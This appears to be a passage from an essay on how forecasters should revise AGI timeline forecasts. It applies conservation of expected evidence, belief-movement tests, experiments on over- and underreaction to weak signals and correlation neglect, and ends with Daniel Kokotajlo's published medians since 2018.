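| 1 | 93% | 73% | 11 |
| 5 | 71% | 65% | 15 |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 20 |
| 15 | 35% | 29% | 25 |

People joke that AGI is always ten years away. For this forecaster it always is, and they are being consistent.

The rule applies to the probability of arrival by a fixed date and to the average arrival date, but not to the median, and most published timelines are medians. At the start, the forecaster has a 93% chance of moving to a median of year 11, and a 7% chance that AGI arrives about halfway through the first year. The average is 10.3 years, so they should expect their median to move later by about four months. The best way to check whether someone is breaking the rule is therefore to ask for their probability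 that AGI arrives by a particular date.

A forecaster may also have updated even if their timeline hasn't moved. If their median remains at year 10 after a year without AGI, other evidence must have offset the quiet year. The quiet year alone would have lowered the probability of AGI by year 10 from 50% to 46%, so returning to 50% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.15 in favour of AGI by year 10.

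How much a forecaster should update after a quiet year depends on when they expected AGI. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction curves* (2022) gives formulas for yearly chances that rise or fall over time. Suppose two more forecasters also start at 75% for the next twenty years. One thinks AGI will either come very soon or take a long time, gives the first year a 27% chance, and should drop to 66% after a quiet year. The other expects the yearly chance to grow in proportion to the time elapsed, gives the first year only 0.3%, and should drop to 74.9%. Being unsure of the yearly chance has an effect similar to that of the first forecaster's view, because each quiet year is also evidence that the yearly chance is low.

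Whether a forecast drifts like this depends on the question. The same essay shows that a forecast of what will happen on a fixed date, such as who will win an election, shouldn't change just because time passes. If the question is which of two events will come first, the forecast can drift either way, or up and then down.

### What expected news should do to a forecast

News that a forecaster was certain of should change nothing. News that they merely expected should still change their forecast a little, because it might not have come. The equation at the start of this section gives a limit on how much:

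P(H | E) ≤ P(H) / P(E)

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 30% probability and is 95% sure that a model with certain abilities will appear this year. When the model appears, their probability of AGI by 2035 can rise to at most 31.6% (30%/0.95). It can rise that far only if the model's failure to appear would have ruled out AGI by 2035.

The same limit applies to a whole year of news. If ten such results were independent, the chance of all ten was about 60%, so together they could raise the forecast to at most 50%. If they shared a cause and the chance of all ten was 85%, the limit is 35%. A forecaster who expected the year's results can't justify a large update by reacting to each one separately.

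In practice, people often feel their beliefs shift a lot when something they predicted happens. Carlsmith describes reading a 2023 paper in which 25 AI agents lived in a small simulated town and organised a Valentine's Day party. He felt more inclined to think that we live in a simulation, although a year earlier he would have thought such an experiment very likely to happen.

A shift like this means either the old forecast or the new reaction is wrong. Carlsmith usually trusts the later judgement, since his future self will have seen more, but he makes an exception for known biases. Someone with a flying phobia shouldn't raise their current estimate of the chance of a crash just because they know they will be terrified on the plane. He also thinks that people whose old number was too low should say "oops" and change it, since staying close to a bad forecast for consistency only makes the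 next one worse.

### Updates that come from thinking

Forecasters sometimes change their minds without any news. In a 2021 report, Carlsmith put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. He also gave a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then, which implied a risk of about 8% if it did. Soon after publishing, he realised that if he were actually facing such systems, he would be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant, and he later more than doubled his estimate.

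The proof of the rule doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the forecaster has already worked out everything that follows from their beliefs. Skyrms discusses learning by thought alone, which Good called "dynamic probability". He shows that Good's theorem about free evidence still holds for people who trust their own future thinking, meaning that if they learned they would end up at 40%, they would go to 40% now. These people must also obey the rule, so if they expect a week of careful thought to shorten their timelines on average, they should shorten them before they begin.

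But unfinished thinking doesn't explain every predictable update. Demski stresses that the universal law case would be the same for a perfect reasoner.

Reading someone else's argument falls between thinking and observing data. Demski used to ignore arguments from people who had clearly set out to defend a conclusion, because they select their evidence. He now thinks this was a mistake, because it would mean rejecting a valid mathematical proof whenever its author had hoped to find one. He recommends estimating how convincing the case should look given the amount of selection, then updating on how much more or less convincing it actually is.

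Suppose a reader gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance and is about to read an essay by a well-known believer in short timelines. They think there is a 60% chance that the essay will make a strong case. If a strong case would raise their estimate to 33%, a weak one has to lower it to 25.5%. A weak case should therefore lengthen their timelines, even if every argument in it points to an early date.

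## How much should a timeline forecast move in a week or a year?

A forecaster at 50% on a question that will have an answer in ten years should expect their forecast to move by about 2 percentage points in a typical week and 16 in a typical year, if the evidence arrives evenly. Conservation of expected evidence makes the average change zero, and for a yes-or-no question it also determines the average size of the changes.

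### The movement limit

Take the question of whether AGI will arrive within ten years. Let p₀ be a forecaster's probability today, and p₁, p₂ and so on their later ones. Belief movement is the sum of the squared changes:

movement = (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + …

Write E[x] for the average value that the forecaster expects x to have. Expanding the first square gives E[p₁²] − 2p₀E[p₁] + p₀². Since E[p₁] equals p₀, this simplifies to

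E[(p₁ − p₀)²] = E[p₁²] − p₀²

The same holds for every later change. When the changes are added up, the squares in between cancel, which leaves the expected square of the last probability minus the square of the first. Once the answer is known, the last probability is 0 or 1, and each of those numbers is its own square. Its expected square is therefore just its expected value, p₀, and so

expected total movement = p₀ − p₀² = p₀(1 − p₀)

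*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) illustrates this with two coin tosses. The probability that both land heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, it falls to zero, a movement of 0.25², or 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a movement of 0.25² + 0.5², or 0.3125. The average is 0.1875, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

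If a forecast starts at 50%, its squared changes have an expected total of 0.25, the highest possible value. Spread evenly over ten years, that is 0.025 a year. The square root of 0.025 is about 0.16, so a typical change over a year is about 16 percentage points.

| Starting probability | Expected total movement | Typical change in a week | Typical change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.2 points | 16 points |
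| 20% | 0.16 | 1.8 points | 13 points |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 1.0 points | 7 points |

A typical year's change is only about seven times a typical week's, because many of the weekly changes cancel out.

Sixteen points takes a forecaster from 50% to 66%, or odds of about 2 to 1, which requires one bit of evidence. So close followers of AI, who have often updated by a bit or less in a year, weren't showing stubbornness by doing so. The benchmark pass in the first section moved a forecaster by 2.9 points, slightly more than the weekly figure. Someone who made 300 changes of 2.9 points in a year, some up and some down, would use up the expected movement of the whole decade.

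### How often should a forecast change by a point?

The AI safety researchers Thomas Kwa and Lawrence Chan addressed this question in *You should update by ±1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*. They wrote about the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, but the same arithmetic applies to timeline forecasts.

Kwa imagined a forecast that starts at 50% and moves up or down one point at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%. Each step adds 0.01², or 0.0001, to the movement, so reaching 0.25 takes 2,500 steps on average. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is four or five one-point changes a week. Kwa didn't expect real forecasts to change quite so often, because a few large events account for much of the movement and many forecasts start far from 50%. He guessed that an ideal market price would move by a point in perhaps half of all weeks.

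Chan accepted the arithmetic but thought it depended too much on the one-point steps. The number of steps falls with the square of their size, so a forecast that moves ten points at a time needs only 25 of them, or one every five months. The average can also be misleading. A forecast that starts at 1% needs 99 one-point steps on average, but it has a 50% chance of reaching zero on the first step, which ends the process. The average is high because a few runs are very long.

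In Chan's most extreme case, the forecaster learns only whether the event has happened. This is the previous section's example of a 50% chance spread evenly over ten years. Over those ten years, the expected number of weeks in which the forecast changes by more than one point is only one half. This forecaster also obeys the movement limit. The total movement is about 0.0006 if the event never happens and averages about 0.5 if it does.

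Chan was also wary of applying this kind of mathematics to beliefs at all. He recalled that Nassim Taleb, who writes about risk, started from a similar random process and reached the absurd conclusion that the election forecasts on the website FiveThirtyEight were obviously wrong. Taleb's reason was that the forecasts either didn't change in a bell-curve pattern or didn't stay near 50% until just before the election.

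Other readers objected that evidence comes in bursts. One reply compared this with the S&P 500 stock index, which moves by 10% in a week only a couple of times a decade but often moves by 1%. Bursts leave less movement for ordinary weeks, but not drastically less. If rare jumps account for half of the expected movement in the ten-year example, the other half still allows typical weekly changes of about 1.6 points. News about a single AI model can also take months to come out. The company publishes test scores, then the public tries the model, and then developers build tools that show what else it can do.

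Kwa and Chan eventually agreed that some reasonable models imply a one-point change in most weeks and others don't. They also agreed that Chan's extreme case almost never describes a sufficiently smart forecaster, who would find some evidence before the event. Kwa thought people could reasonably make many small updates about AI. Chan was unsure whether most people should, but found it plausible for someone who learns a lot about AI every week. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) found in *Small steps to accuracy* that skilled forecasters tend to update in small steps.

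Neither of them recommended aiming for a quota of updates. They thought people forecast better by thinking about the problem directly than by fixating on individual news articles or counting their own changes of mind.

The arithmetic is more useful for checking updates after making them. One reader noticed that their probability of catastrophe often moved by five percentage points within one to three weeks. Starting from 50%, a forecaster should expect about 100 five-point changes in ten years, or ten a year. This reader was making 17 to 52 a year, and concluded that they were updating too much.

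### Movement without learning

The reader's check assumes that the evidence will arrive evenly until the question has an answer. Augenblick and Rabin's test drops that assumption, so it also works on forecasts that are still open. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Over any period, a calibrated forecaster's expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty:

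E[movement] = E[uncertainty at the start − uncertainty at the end]

A forecaster who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain is therefore probably overreacting to news. For a single change from p to q, movement minus uncertainty reduction equals (2p − 1)(p − q). This is positive whenever the forecaster moves from one side of 50% back towards it, so too much movement means that the forecaster keeps taking confident positions and then retreating from them.

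Excess movement can come from overreaction to new evidence or from base-rate neglect, in which people give too little weight to what they believed before it. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulation, giving each new signal 15% too much weight produces 16% too much movement, while giving earlier beliefs 15% too little weight produces 66% too much. Base-rate neglect has the larger effect because it discounts old evidence again with every new signal. A forecaster who judges every new AI model almost from scratch would be making this mistake.

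Underreaction produces too little movement in the same simulation. The test is less suited to detecting a steady drift towards one answer, because a drift from 10% to 50% counts as too much movement and one from 50% to 90% counts as too little.

Suppose two forecasters each publish a probability of AGI by 2040 once a year for five years:

| Forecasts | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty | Result |
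|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 40%, 50%, 40%, 30% | 0.04 | 0.25 − 0.21 = 0.04 | Passes |
| 50%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 50% | 0.04 | 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 | Fails |

Both made four ten-point changes, but only the forecaster who ended at 30% became any surer.

This is hardly evidence against the other forecaster. Suppose a perfectly calibrated person starts at 50%, and each year's news is equally likely to move them up or down by ten percentage points. After four years, they have a 3 in 8 chance of being back at 50%, which fails the test, and a 1 in 2 chance of being at 30% or 70%, which passes it exactly. They also have a 1 in 8 chance of being at 10% or 90%, where their uncertainty has fallen by 0.16 and they seem to have moved too little. The average reduction across these outcomes is 0.04, which matches the rule.

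A single forecast history has to be very erratic to show that someone moved too much. For a forecast that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a calibrated person has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. Reaching even 1.31 would take 131 ten-point changes. No single history can show that someone moved too little, because a calibrated forecast can move towards the right answer in tiny steps, as Chan's did when the event never happened.

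Large swings become suspicious after fewer repetitions than small ones. Denain and Steinhardt's forecasting lecture *Beliefs Across Time* gives a limit on how often a calibrated probability can cross between two levels. A calibrated forecast at 20% has at most a one in four chance of ever reaching 80%, and the same limit applies to falling from 80% to 20%. The chance of going from 20% to 80%, back to 20% and up to 80% again is therefore at most 1 in 64.

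### How real forecasts score

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 593,218 forecasts that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement exceeded uncertainty reduction by 20%, and 64% of the volunteers moved their forecasts too much. Those who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second. The correlation was 0.23 for everyone and 0.71 for people who made more forecasts than average, so excess movement seems to be a fairly stable habit.

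Careless reporting can't easily explain the 20% excess movement. Random errors in the reported numbers do add movement, but in a simulation, errors that spread most reports across a 20-point band around a true belief of 50% added only 8%. To explain the whole excess, the band would have to be almost 50 points wide. Rounding also had little effect, sometimes increasing movement and sometimes reducing it.

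Betting markets did much better. On Betfair, a British betting exchange, prices for 286,257 sporting events moved 4.6% too much, and the excess fell to 1.2% after Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. Forecasts by an algorithm at the baseball website FanGraphs moved about 7% too little across 11,753 games.

The FanGraphs algorithm is well calibrated because its forecasts are how often teams in similar positions have won in the past. Yet it fails the movement test, perhaps because it can use a piece of information at one point in a game and not use it later. A good calibration record therefore doesn't guarantee good updating. Someone who forgot everything except the latest piece of news, but interpreted it correctly, could be perfectly calibrated even though their forecasts never stopped swinging.

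None of these data concern AI timelines, and the volunteers' questions all resolved within a few years. The results make it plausible that people who follow the news closely revise their forecasts too much while a question is open, but they don't suggest that every large revision of a timeline is a mistake.

### Why a median can jump

The movement limit, like conservation of expected evidence, applies to the probability of AGI by a fixed date but not to the median arrival date. Suppose a forecaster gives a 48% chance that AGI arrives before 2031, a 4% chance spread evenly over the next twenty years, and a 48% chance that it arrives later or never. The median is the start of 2041. If some news raises the chance of arrival before 2031 to 50%, the median drops to the start of 2031. A two-point change is ordinary for a week, but a journalist could truthfully report that the forecaster's timeline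 had shortened by ten years.

For small changes, a rough conversion is

change in median, in years ≈ change in the probability of arrival by the old median date ÷ probability per year around that date

A forecaster whose median date for AGI is ten years away, and who gives each year around that date a 5% chance, would move their median by about five months in a typical week and three years in a typical year. These estimates are high because they assume that the evidence arrives evenly. If most of the uncertainty will remain until AGI arrives or doesn't, the median should move much less in the meantime, apart from getting later with each year that passes without AGI.

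The mean arrival date does obey a version of the rule: its expected squared movement equals the expected reduction in the variance of the date. If a forecaster's uncertainty about the date has a standard deviation of 15 years, the squared changes in their mean should eventually add up to 225 on average. Divided evenly over 25 years, that is 9 per year, or a typical change of three years in the mean each year. But Augenblick and Rabin prove that without some information about this standard deviation, no sequence of means is too erratic to be rational. A more basic problem is that the mean is undefined if AGI might never be built, which a LessWrong post summarised in PulseAugur's *AI experts clarify AGI timeline definitions, favoring median over mean* gives as a reason to use medians.

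Anyone who tests a published forecast also has to know whether it is a mean, a median or a mode (the most likely value). Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, point out that a rational person asked for a single figure might give any of the three. They found that the Federal Reserve's forecasts of American economic output looked most like means, while people's forecasts of their own incomes looked most like modes.

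Collecting the whole distribution would be better. A forecaster could divide the future into periods, including one for "later or never", and publish a probability for each. Augenblick and Rabin show that the test still works if we add up the movements and the uncertainties across all the periods. For four periods at 25% each, the expected total movement is 4 × 0.1875, or 0.75. Wilkinson (2026) proposes a statistical test of calibration for sequences of whole distributions in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*.

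### Movement that isn't an update

Some apparent changes in timelines are only changes in what people report. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), the AI Futures Project objects that several newspapers compared its old modal year with a newer median-based figure. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its median is usually later than its mode, so the comparison exaggerates any delay. The newer figure is the output of a model with every input set to its median, which the group notes can differ significantly from the median of the model's forecasts. Some of the articles also credited Daniel Kokotajlo with a result based on Eli Lifland's inputs.

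Changing the milestone can also make a forecast seem to move. In April 2025, Lifland's median was 2030 for a superhuman coder and 2031 for AGI. A reader who saw the first figure in one article and the second in another might think he had added a year to his timeline, when he hadn't changed his mind.

Even a consistent forecaster can publish medians that seem to conflict, because the median gap between two events needn't equal the gap between their medians, as a comment on *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* explains. Suppose a forecaster considers three scenarios equally likely: weak AGI in 2028 and strong AGI in 2030, weak in 2030 and strong in 2040, or weak in 2045 and strong in 2046. The median dates are 2030 and 2040, ten years apart. But the gaps within the scenarios are two years, ten years and one year, so the median gap is two years. Someone who switched between asking for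 the two dates and asking for the gap could mistake the eight-year difference for an update.

### When the answer is decades away

For a question that takes thirty years to settle, the same expected movement is spread over three times as long. From 50%, with evidence arriving evenly, a typical change is about 1.3 points in a week and 9 in a year. A much larger change in one year can still be right, since the evidence may be concentrated then, but it leaves less uncertainty to resolve later. Someone who goes from 50% to 80% has cut their expected future movement from 0.25 to 0.16, and should expect to change their mind less from then on. If they are back at 50% a year later and at 80% again the year after that, they are probably reacting too strongly.

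Nobody can collect enough long-range AGI forecasts from one person to test them properly. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main statistical test only when the total movement across all the forecast histories is at least 3. A question that starts at 50% produces an average movement of 0.25 by the time it resolves, so the test needs at least twelve such questions. Probabilities of AGI by twelve different dates would count as little more than one question, because the same news would move all of them. Shorter questions about next year's models would supply the data much sooner, and would show whether a person habitually moves too much, though not whether their timeline is right.

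## Do people react too much or too little to weak signals?

The movement test can show that a person's forecasts swing too much, but not which kinds of news cause the swings. Laboratory experiments can show this because the experimenters set the strength of each signal and can calculate the correct update with Bayes' rule. In these experiments, people usually react too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones. The switch happens at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, and most of the AI news in the earlier examples is weaker than that.

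### One card from an unknown deck

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) tested 500 people online. A computer chose a green or a purple deck at random. In the main version, the decks were mirror images, so if 55% of the green deck's cards were diamonds, 55% of the purple deck's were spades. Participants knew these shares, saw one card from the chosen deck and estimated the chance that the deck was green. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of a large bonus.

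A diamond in this example has a likelihood ratio of 55/45, or 1.22, so the right answer is 55%. The experiment used 16 signal strengths. The more common suit made up barely more than half of the deck at the weakest and about 95% at the strongest.

When the more common suit's share was below 60%, people's answers were too extreme, and they acted as if the weakest cards were twice as informative as they were. Above two thirds, their answers were too cautious. Augenblick and colleagues put the switching point at 64%, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.78, or 0.83 bits. The switching point varied with deck size, and was 61% for decks of 337 cards and 68% for decks of 1,665.

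A simple formula fits the average answers well:

perceived weight = 0.88 × (true weight)^0.76

with both weights in nats. The table applies it to some likelihood ratios from earlier sections.

| True likelihood ratio | Correct move from 50% | Typical move by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 51.2% | 52.2% |
| 1.125 (the benchmark pass) | 52.9% | 54.3% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 61% |
| 4.5 | 82% | 77% |
| 20 | 95% | 88% |

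These small errors build up over many results. Sixty independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.05, should take even odds to about 19 to 1, but someone who overreacted to each one as this formula predicts would reach about 200 to 1.

Whether people would really do that depends on how they receive the results. When participants saw three cards at once, they gave them less weight than a single card that justified the same answer. A person might therefore overreact to AI results that arrive one at a time, yet underreact to a list of them at the end of the year. (Participants always did the single-card rounds first, so they may just have become more cautious as the experiment went on.)

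People also bought too much weak evidence and too little of the stronger kind. When they could buy cards before seeing them, most bought at least one from decks split 55/45 or closer to even, although the information wasn't worth the price. From decks split 73/27, it was worth buying three cards, but 81% bought fewer. Curiosity may explain some of the unnecessary purchases, but it doesn't explain why people bought too few cards from the 73/27 decks.

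### Why the error changes sign

Augenblick and colleagues attribute the pattern to imprecise perception. People usually know which way a signal points, but have only a rough idea of how informative it is. If they realise their estimate is rough, they adjust it towards the strength signals usually have. This raises their estimates for weak signals and lowers them for strong ones. Someone with no idea how strong any signal was would react to all of them by the same moderate amount.

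The differences between participants fit this explanation. People whose answers were more erratic, which suggests less precise perception, made larger errors in both directions, as did people who scored poorly on a short reasoning test. Errors shrank with practice, and people who said they followed the news closely overreacted less to weak cards. Of the 72 people who drew from an evenly split deck, 69 answered exactly "50%", so a reluctance to give that answer can't explain the overreaction.

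Card decks are artificial, so the published version, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), adds an experiment with 500 basketball fans. The fans estimated a team's chance of winning an imaginary game before and after it scored. They had no figures, so they relied on their knowledge of basketball. A basket is weak evidence about the result in the first quarter and much stronger evidence in the fourth. On average, the fans overreacted in the first quarter and underreacted in the fourth, switching from one to the other in the third.

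Betting and financial markets show a similar pattern. Nobody knows the true strength of each piece of news in these markets, so Augenblick and colleagues used the time left until the outcome as a proxy for it and applied the movement test. They examined more than five million Betfair transactions across five sports and about two decades of S&P 500 options prices. Betting prices moved more than the reduction in uncertainty justified early in a game and less than it justified near the end. Options prices also moved too much until roughly two weeks before expiry.

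Early in games, the excess movement was as if the price rose three points and fell back in every twenty-fourth of a match without bettors learning anything. Random noise in the prices could produce that excess, but it would add movement at every stage, so it can't explain why prices moved too little near the end.

### What became of conservatism

For decades, psychologists mostly reported the opposite error, underreaction. Ward Edwards argued in 1968 that people are conservative Bayesians, who change their beliefs in the right direction but not by enough. In a 2019 review of the research, the economist Daniel Benjamin also concluded that underreaction was by far the dominant bias.

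The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the older experiments mainly studied signals strong enough to produce caution. Benjamin's survey lists over 500 experimental conditions like the card task, from 21 papers, and Augenblick and colleagues point out that none used a signal weaker than a 60/40 split, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Benjamin had already noticed that the caution grew with the strength of the signal. People also tend to give several signals too little weight when they see them together, which may have added to the caution.

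Whether people overreact or underreact also depends on the kind of question. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people given the same information underreacted when inferring a hidden fact but overreacted when revising a forecast of a future outcome. An AI timeline is a forecast, although much of the reasoning behind it concerns hidden facts such as the underlying pace of progress. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, have a model that predicts overreaction in complex environments with noisy signals, a description that fits AI news quite well.

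### How many people count the same evidence twice?

The card experiments used independent draws. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, studied how people use overlapping evidence. Their participants estimated the number of items in an imaginary container, using reports that originated with four computers, each of which made an independent and equally reliable estimate.

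In one round, the true number was 10 and the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. The best answer was their average, 7.75. One group of participants saw all four estimates. The other group saw the first computer's 12 and reports from three intermediaries, each of which had averaged that 12 with one of the other estimates, giving 10.5, 11 and 6. Anyone could recover the original estimates. For example, if 12 and another number average 10.5, the other number must be 9. But a person who simply averaged the four visible numbers would get 9.88 instead of 7.75, because the 12 contributed to all four.

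Participants saw a diagram of who averaged which numbers, had five minutes for each of ten rounds, and were paid for accuracy. Enke and Zimmermann scored their answers on a scale where 0 means the correct average and 1 means complete double-counting. The median score was 0.05 among the 47 people who received independent reports and 0.68 among the 47 who received overlapping ones.

People varied widely around the median. Enke and Zimmermann fitted a statistical model to all 94 people who saw overlapping reports, including a second group who worked for higher pay. The best-fitting version sorted them into three types. About 69% double-counted almost fully, with a typical score of 0.83, and 14% were close to correct. The other 17% answered erratically, with an average score of 0.56.

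Further groups did altered versions of the task:

| Version of the task with overlapping reports | Median double-counting |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 |
| Three times the pay | 0.65 |
| Trading in a market, with feedback after every round | 0.69 |
| A hint to think about what the intermediaries do | 0.09 |
| Advice to work out the average of the computers' estimates | 0.00 |
| A simpler set of reports | 0.00 |

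Higher pay and market feedback made almost no difference, and ten rounds of practice didn't help, but a hint about where to look nearly eliminated the error. So most people can do the arithmetic but don't notice that they need to.

In another version of the experiment, the intermediaries multiplied independent estimates by 1.5 before passing them on, and nearly all participants corrected for it. A reader of AI news might likewise discount a company's habitual exaggeration but still count five articles about one model as five pieces of evidence.

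An earlier version of the paper, Enke and Zimmermann (2013), includes a test with real news. People estimated Germany's economic growth in 2012 from two newspaper articles about forecasts by different research institutes. They again gave too little weight to the overlap between the forecasts, although it was easy to see.

### How good forecasters update

Experiments with cards and containers have known right answers but last only an hour or two. Atanasov and colleagues studied forecasters over months, in a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 and collected more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions. Their main analysis covers 515 people who worked alone and revised their forecasts on at least ten questions.

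The study separately measures how often forecasters update, how much they change their forecasts, and how often they confirm a forecast by entering the same number again. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that a president will lose office by some date, later enters 25% again, then moves to 45% and finally to 9%. Her update frequency is three, counting the first forecast and the two changes. Her average change is 28 percentage points, and she confirmed her forecast once.

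Atanasov and colleagues measured these habits on half of the questions and used them to predict accuracy on the other half. Their accuracy score runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). An untrained forecaster with average habits would score 0.36. The table shows the predicted score for someone one standard deviation below or above average on a single habit.

| Habit | Below average | Above average |
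|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1: score 0.39 | 2.8: score 0.33 |
| Average size of a change | 10 points: score 0.33 | 31 points: score 0.39 |
| Share of forecasts that repeat the last one | 1%: score 0.35 | 37%: score 0.37 |

The more accurate forecasters changed their forecasts often, made small changes and rarely re-entered an old number. The superforecasters were the top 2% each season and later worked in teams. They made 5.1 forecasts per question with an average change of 11 points, compared with 2.0 forecasts and 20 points in the main group.

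Updating often and updating in small steps seem to reflect different strengths. People who updated often knew more about politics, clicked on more news links and scored higher for open-mindedness. People who made small updates did better on tests of abstract reasoning but did not read more news.

### Do small steps make forecasts accurate?

In the study, people who updated in small steps were already more accurate on their first forecast, and they made small changes because they had less to correct. This is a good reason not to conclude that forecasters should make smaller changes. But frequent updaters started out no better than anyone else and had much better final forecasts, which is what one would expect if updating often helps.

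Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated everyone's forecasts with smaller or larger changes. Shrinking every change by 30% made the final forecasts about 4% less accurate, while enlarging the changes by 20 to 30% made them only 0.3% more accurate. About 65% of forecasters would have done better with larger changes and 25% with smaller ones. Even those who already made small changes would have done slightly better with larger ones.

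At the start of each season, the tournament's organisers randomly assigned about half of the participants to roughly an hour of training on base rates, combining sources and updating on new information. The training improved accuracy by about 8 to 10%. Trained forecasters also made updates that were 12% smaller and 15% more frequent, though the difference in frequency could be due to chance (p = 0.075).

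Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller changes account for 29% of the benefit of training. This estimate is less certain than the benefit itself, because the organisers randomised who received the training, but not the size of people's changes. The organisers taught people to start from how often similar events had happened. This could have improved their first forecasts, which would have raised their accuracy and left them less to correct. The organisers never told anyone to make small changes, and Atanasov and colleagues warn against giving that advice.

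The recalculation suggests that most people reacted too little, but when Atanasov and colleagues applied a version of the movement test, it suggested that forecasts swung too much on average. The results may differ because the recalculation scored only each person's last forecast, when the evidence was often strong, while the movement test covered the whole period. People who overreacted to weak early news and underreacted to strong late news would produce both results.

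### Do Metaculus forecasts have momentum?

If a crowd of forecasters reacts too slowly, a rise in its forecast today should make another rise tomorrow more likely. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tests for this momentum in about 1,000 yes-or-no questions, using the site's public median forecast.

The daily changes showed the opposite. Forecasts that rose one day tended to fall the next, probably because of noise. On a question with few forecasters, one odd prediction can shift the median until others pull it back. Questions with many predictions did show slight momentum from day to day, with a correlation of roughly 0.1, so a one-point rise today predicts a further rise of about a tenth of a point tomorrow. Over two days the momentum disappeared, and the writer admits having to "torture the data" to find any.

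This is fairly good evidence that Metaculus forecasts don't lag the news by a day or two. It doesn't settle whether long-range AI forecasts are sluggish, because slow drift barely shows up in daily data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some forecasts drift up by 0.2 points a day and others drift down by the same amount, while unrelated news typically moves each one by one point a day. The correlation between one day's change and the next would be only about 0.04, but over two months the drift would move each forecast by 12 points. A test for sluggish timeline forecasts would have to compare changes over months or years.

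Noise makes real momentum even harder to detect because it creates reversals that can hide it. Sluggishness may also depend on how many people return to a question. In the Metaculus check, the writer admits to being slow to update on questions they don't follow closely, and tends to revise when a question reaches the front page. A war forecast gets that attention every day, but a question about AI in 2045 might go months without it, so its median could mostly reflect old predictions.

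### Do these results apply to AI timelines?

Much of the evidence suggests that people who follow AI closely will overreact to individual results. Most of those results have likelihood ratios well below 1.8, and their strength is much harder to judge than the strength of a card drawn from a known deck. If people overreact because they perceive a signal's strength imprecisely, they should overreact more to AI news. Forecasting AI timelines also resembles pricing a bet early in a game or an option early in its life, when prices moved too much.

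But in the published version, Augenblick and colleagues say the explanation applies only if people pay attention to the signal, know which way it points, estimate its strength without a consistent bias, and realise that their estimate is imprecise. AI news often fails the second condition, since the same time-horizon trend can rightly lengthen one person's timeline and shorten another's. The third is doubtful for anyone who gets most of their news from company announcements. Many people also ignore minor AI results, and may then react too little to a long run of them.

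To call a reaction too strong, we also need to know what the right reaction would be. If one forecaster gives a new model a ratio of 1.1 and another gives it 3, no card experiment can show which of them is wrong. The switching point of 1.8 is an average over people who faced known odds, so nobody can use it to correct a particular timeline. Nobody can use the superforecasters' 11-point changes that way either, because they came from a tournament whose typical question lasted about three months. Changes of that size should be much rarer on a ten-year question.

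Correlation neglect probably carries over best to AI news, because a person can see that two results share a source without knowing how strong either one is. It may also do more damage than overreaction to weak signals. In the earlier example of ten successes from one trend, multiplying the separate ratios took a forecaster to 90% instead of 67%. If that forecaster also overreacted to each success by the card formula, they would reach 94%, so double-counting accounts for 23 of the 27 percentage points of error. Most of Enke and Zimmermann's participants failed to use a diagram of who copied whom, and people reading AI news don't get one.

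Feedback is the largest difference between the tournament and AI timelines. Tournament forecasters could see their scores and rankings throughout the season, and dozens of their questions resolved each year. Someone forecasting AGI may never see a question about it resolve in time to learn from the result. Forecasters can get feedback on short-term questions about next year's models, but from these they mainly learn to predict test scores. Judging how far a score should move a forecast for 2040 is a separate skill, and they will get almost no feedback on it until much closer to that date.

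## How have published AI timelines moved?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of when AGI will arrive, but some people have published their forecasts for years, and their revisions show how they react to news. Between 2018 and 2023, the best-known forecasts moved years or decades earlier. In 2025, several people who follow AI closely moved their forecasts later. They moved them earlier again in 2026, even before the larger revisions that November.

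### One forecaster's medians since 2018

Daniel Kokotajlo has an unusually long public record of timeline forecasts. The AI Futures Project has collected his medians for AGI, which it defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It inferred the earliest medians from his statements about other milestones. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, which the group interprets as a median of about 2070. By early 2020 he had raised that to 40%, which it interprets as a median of 2050. The twenty-year shift in his inferred median therefore reflects a ten-point change in probability.

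| Date of forecast | Median for AGI | Implied chance of AGI by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 (inferred) | 15% |
| Early 2020 | 2050 (inferred) | 22% |
| November 2020 | 2030 | 52% |
| August 2021 | 2029 | 56% |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 71% |
| January 2025 | 2027 | 81% |
| February 2025 | 2028 | 70% |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 57% |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 50% |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | 64% |

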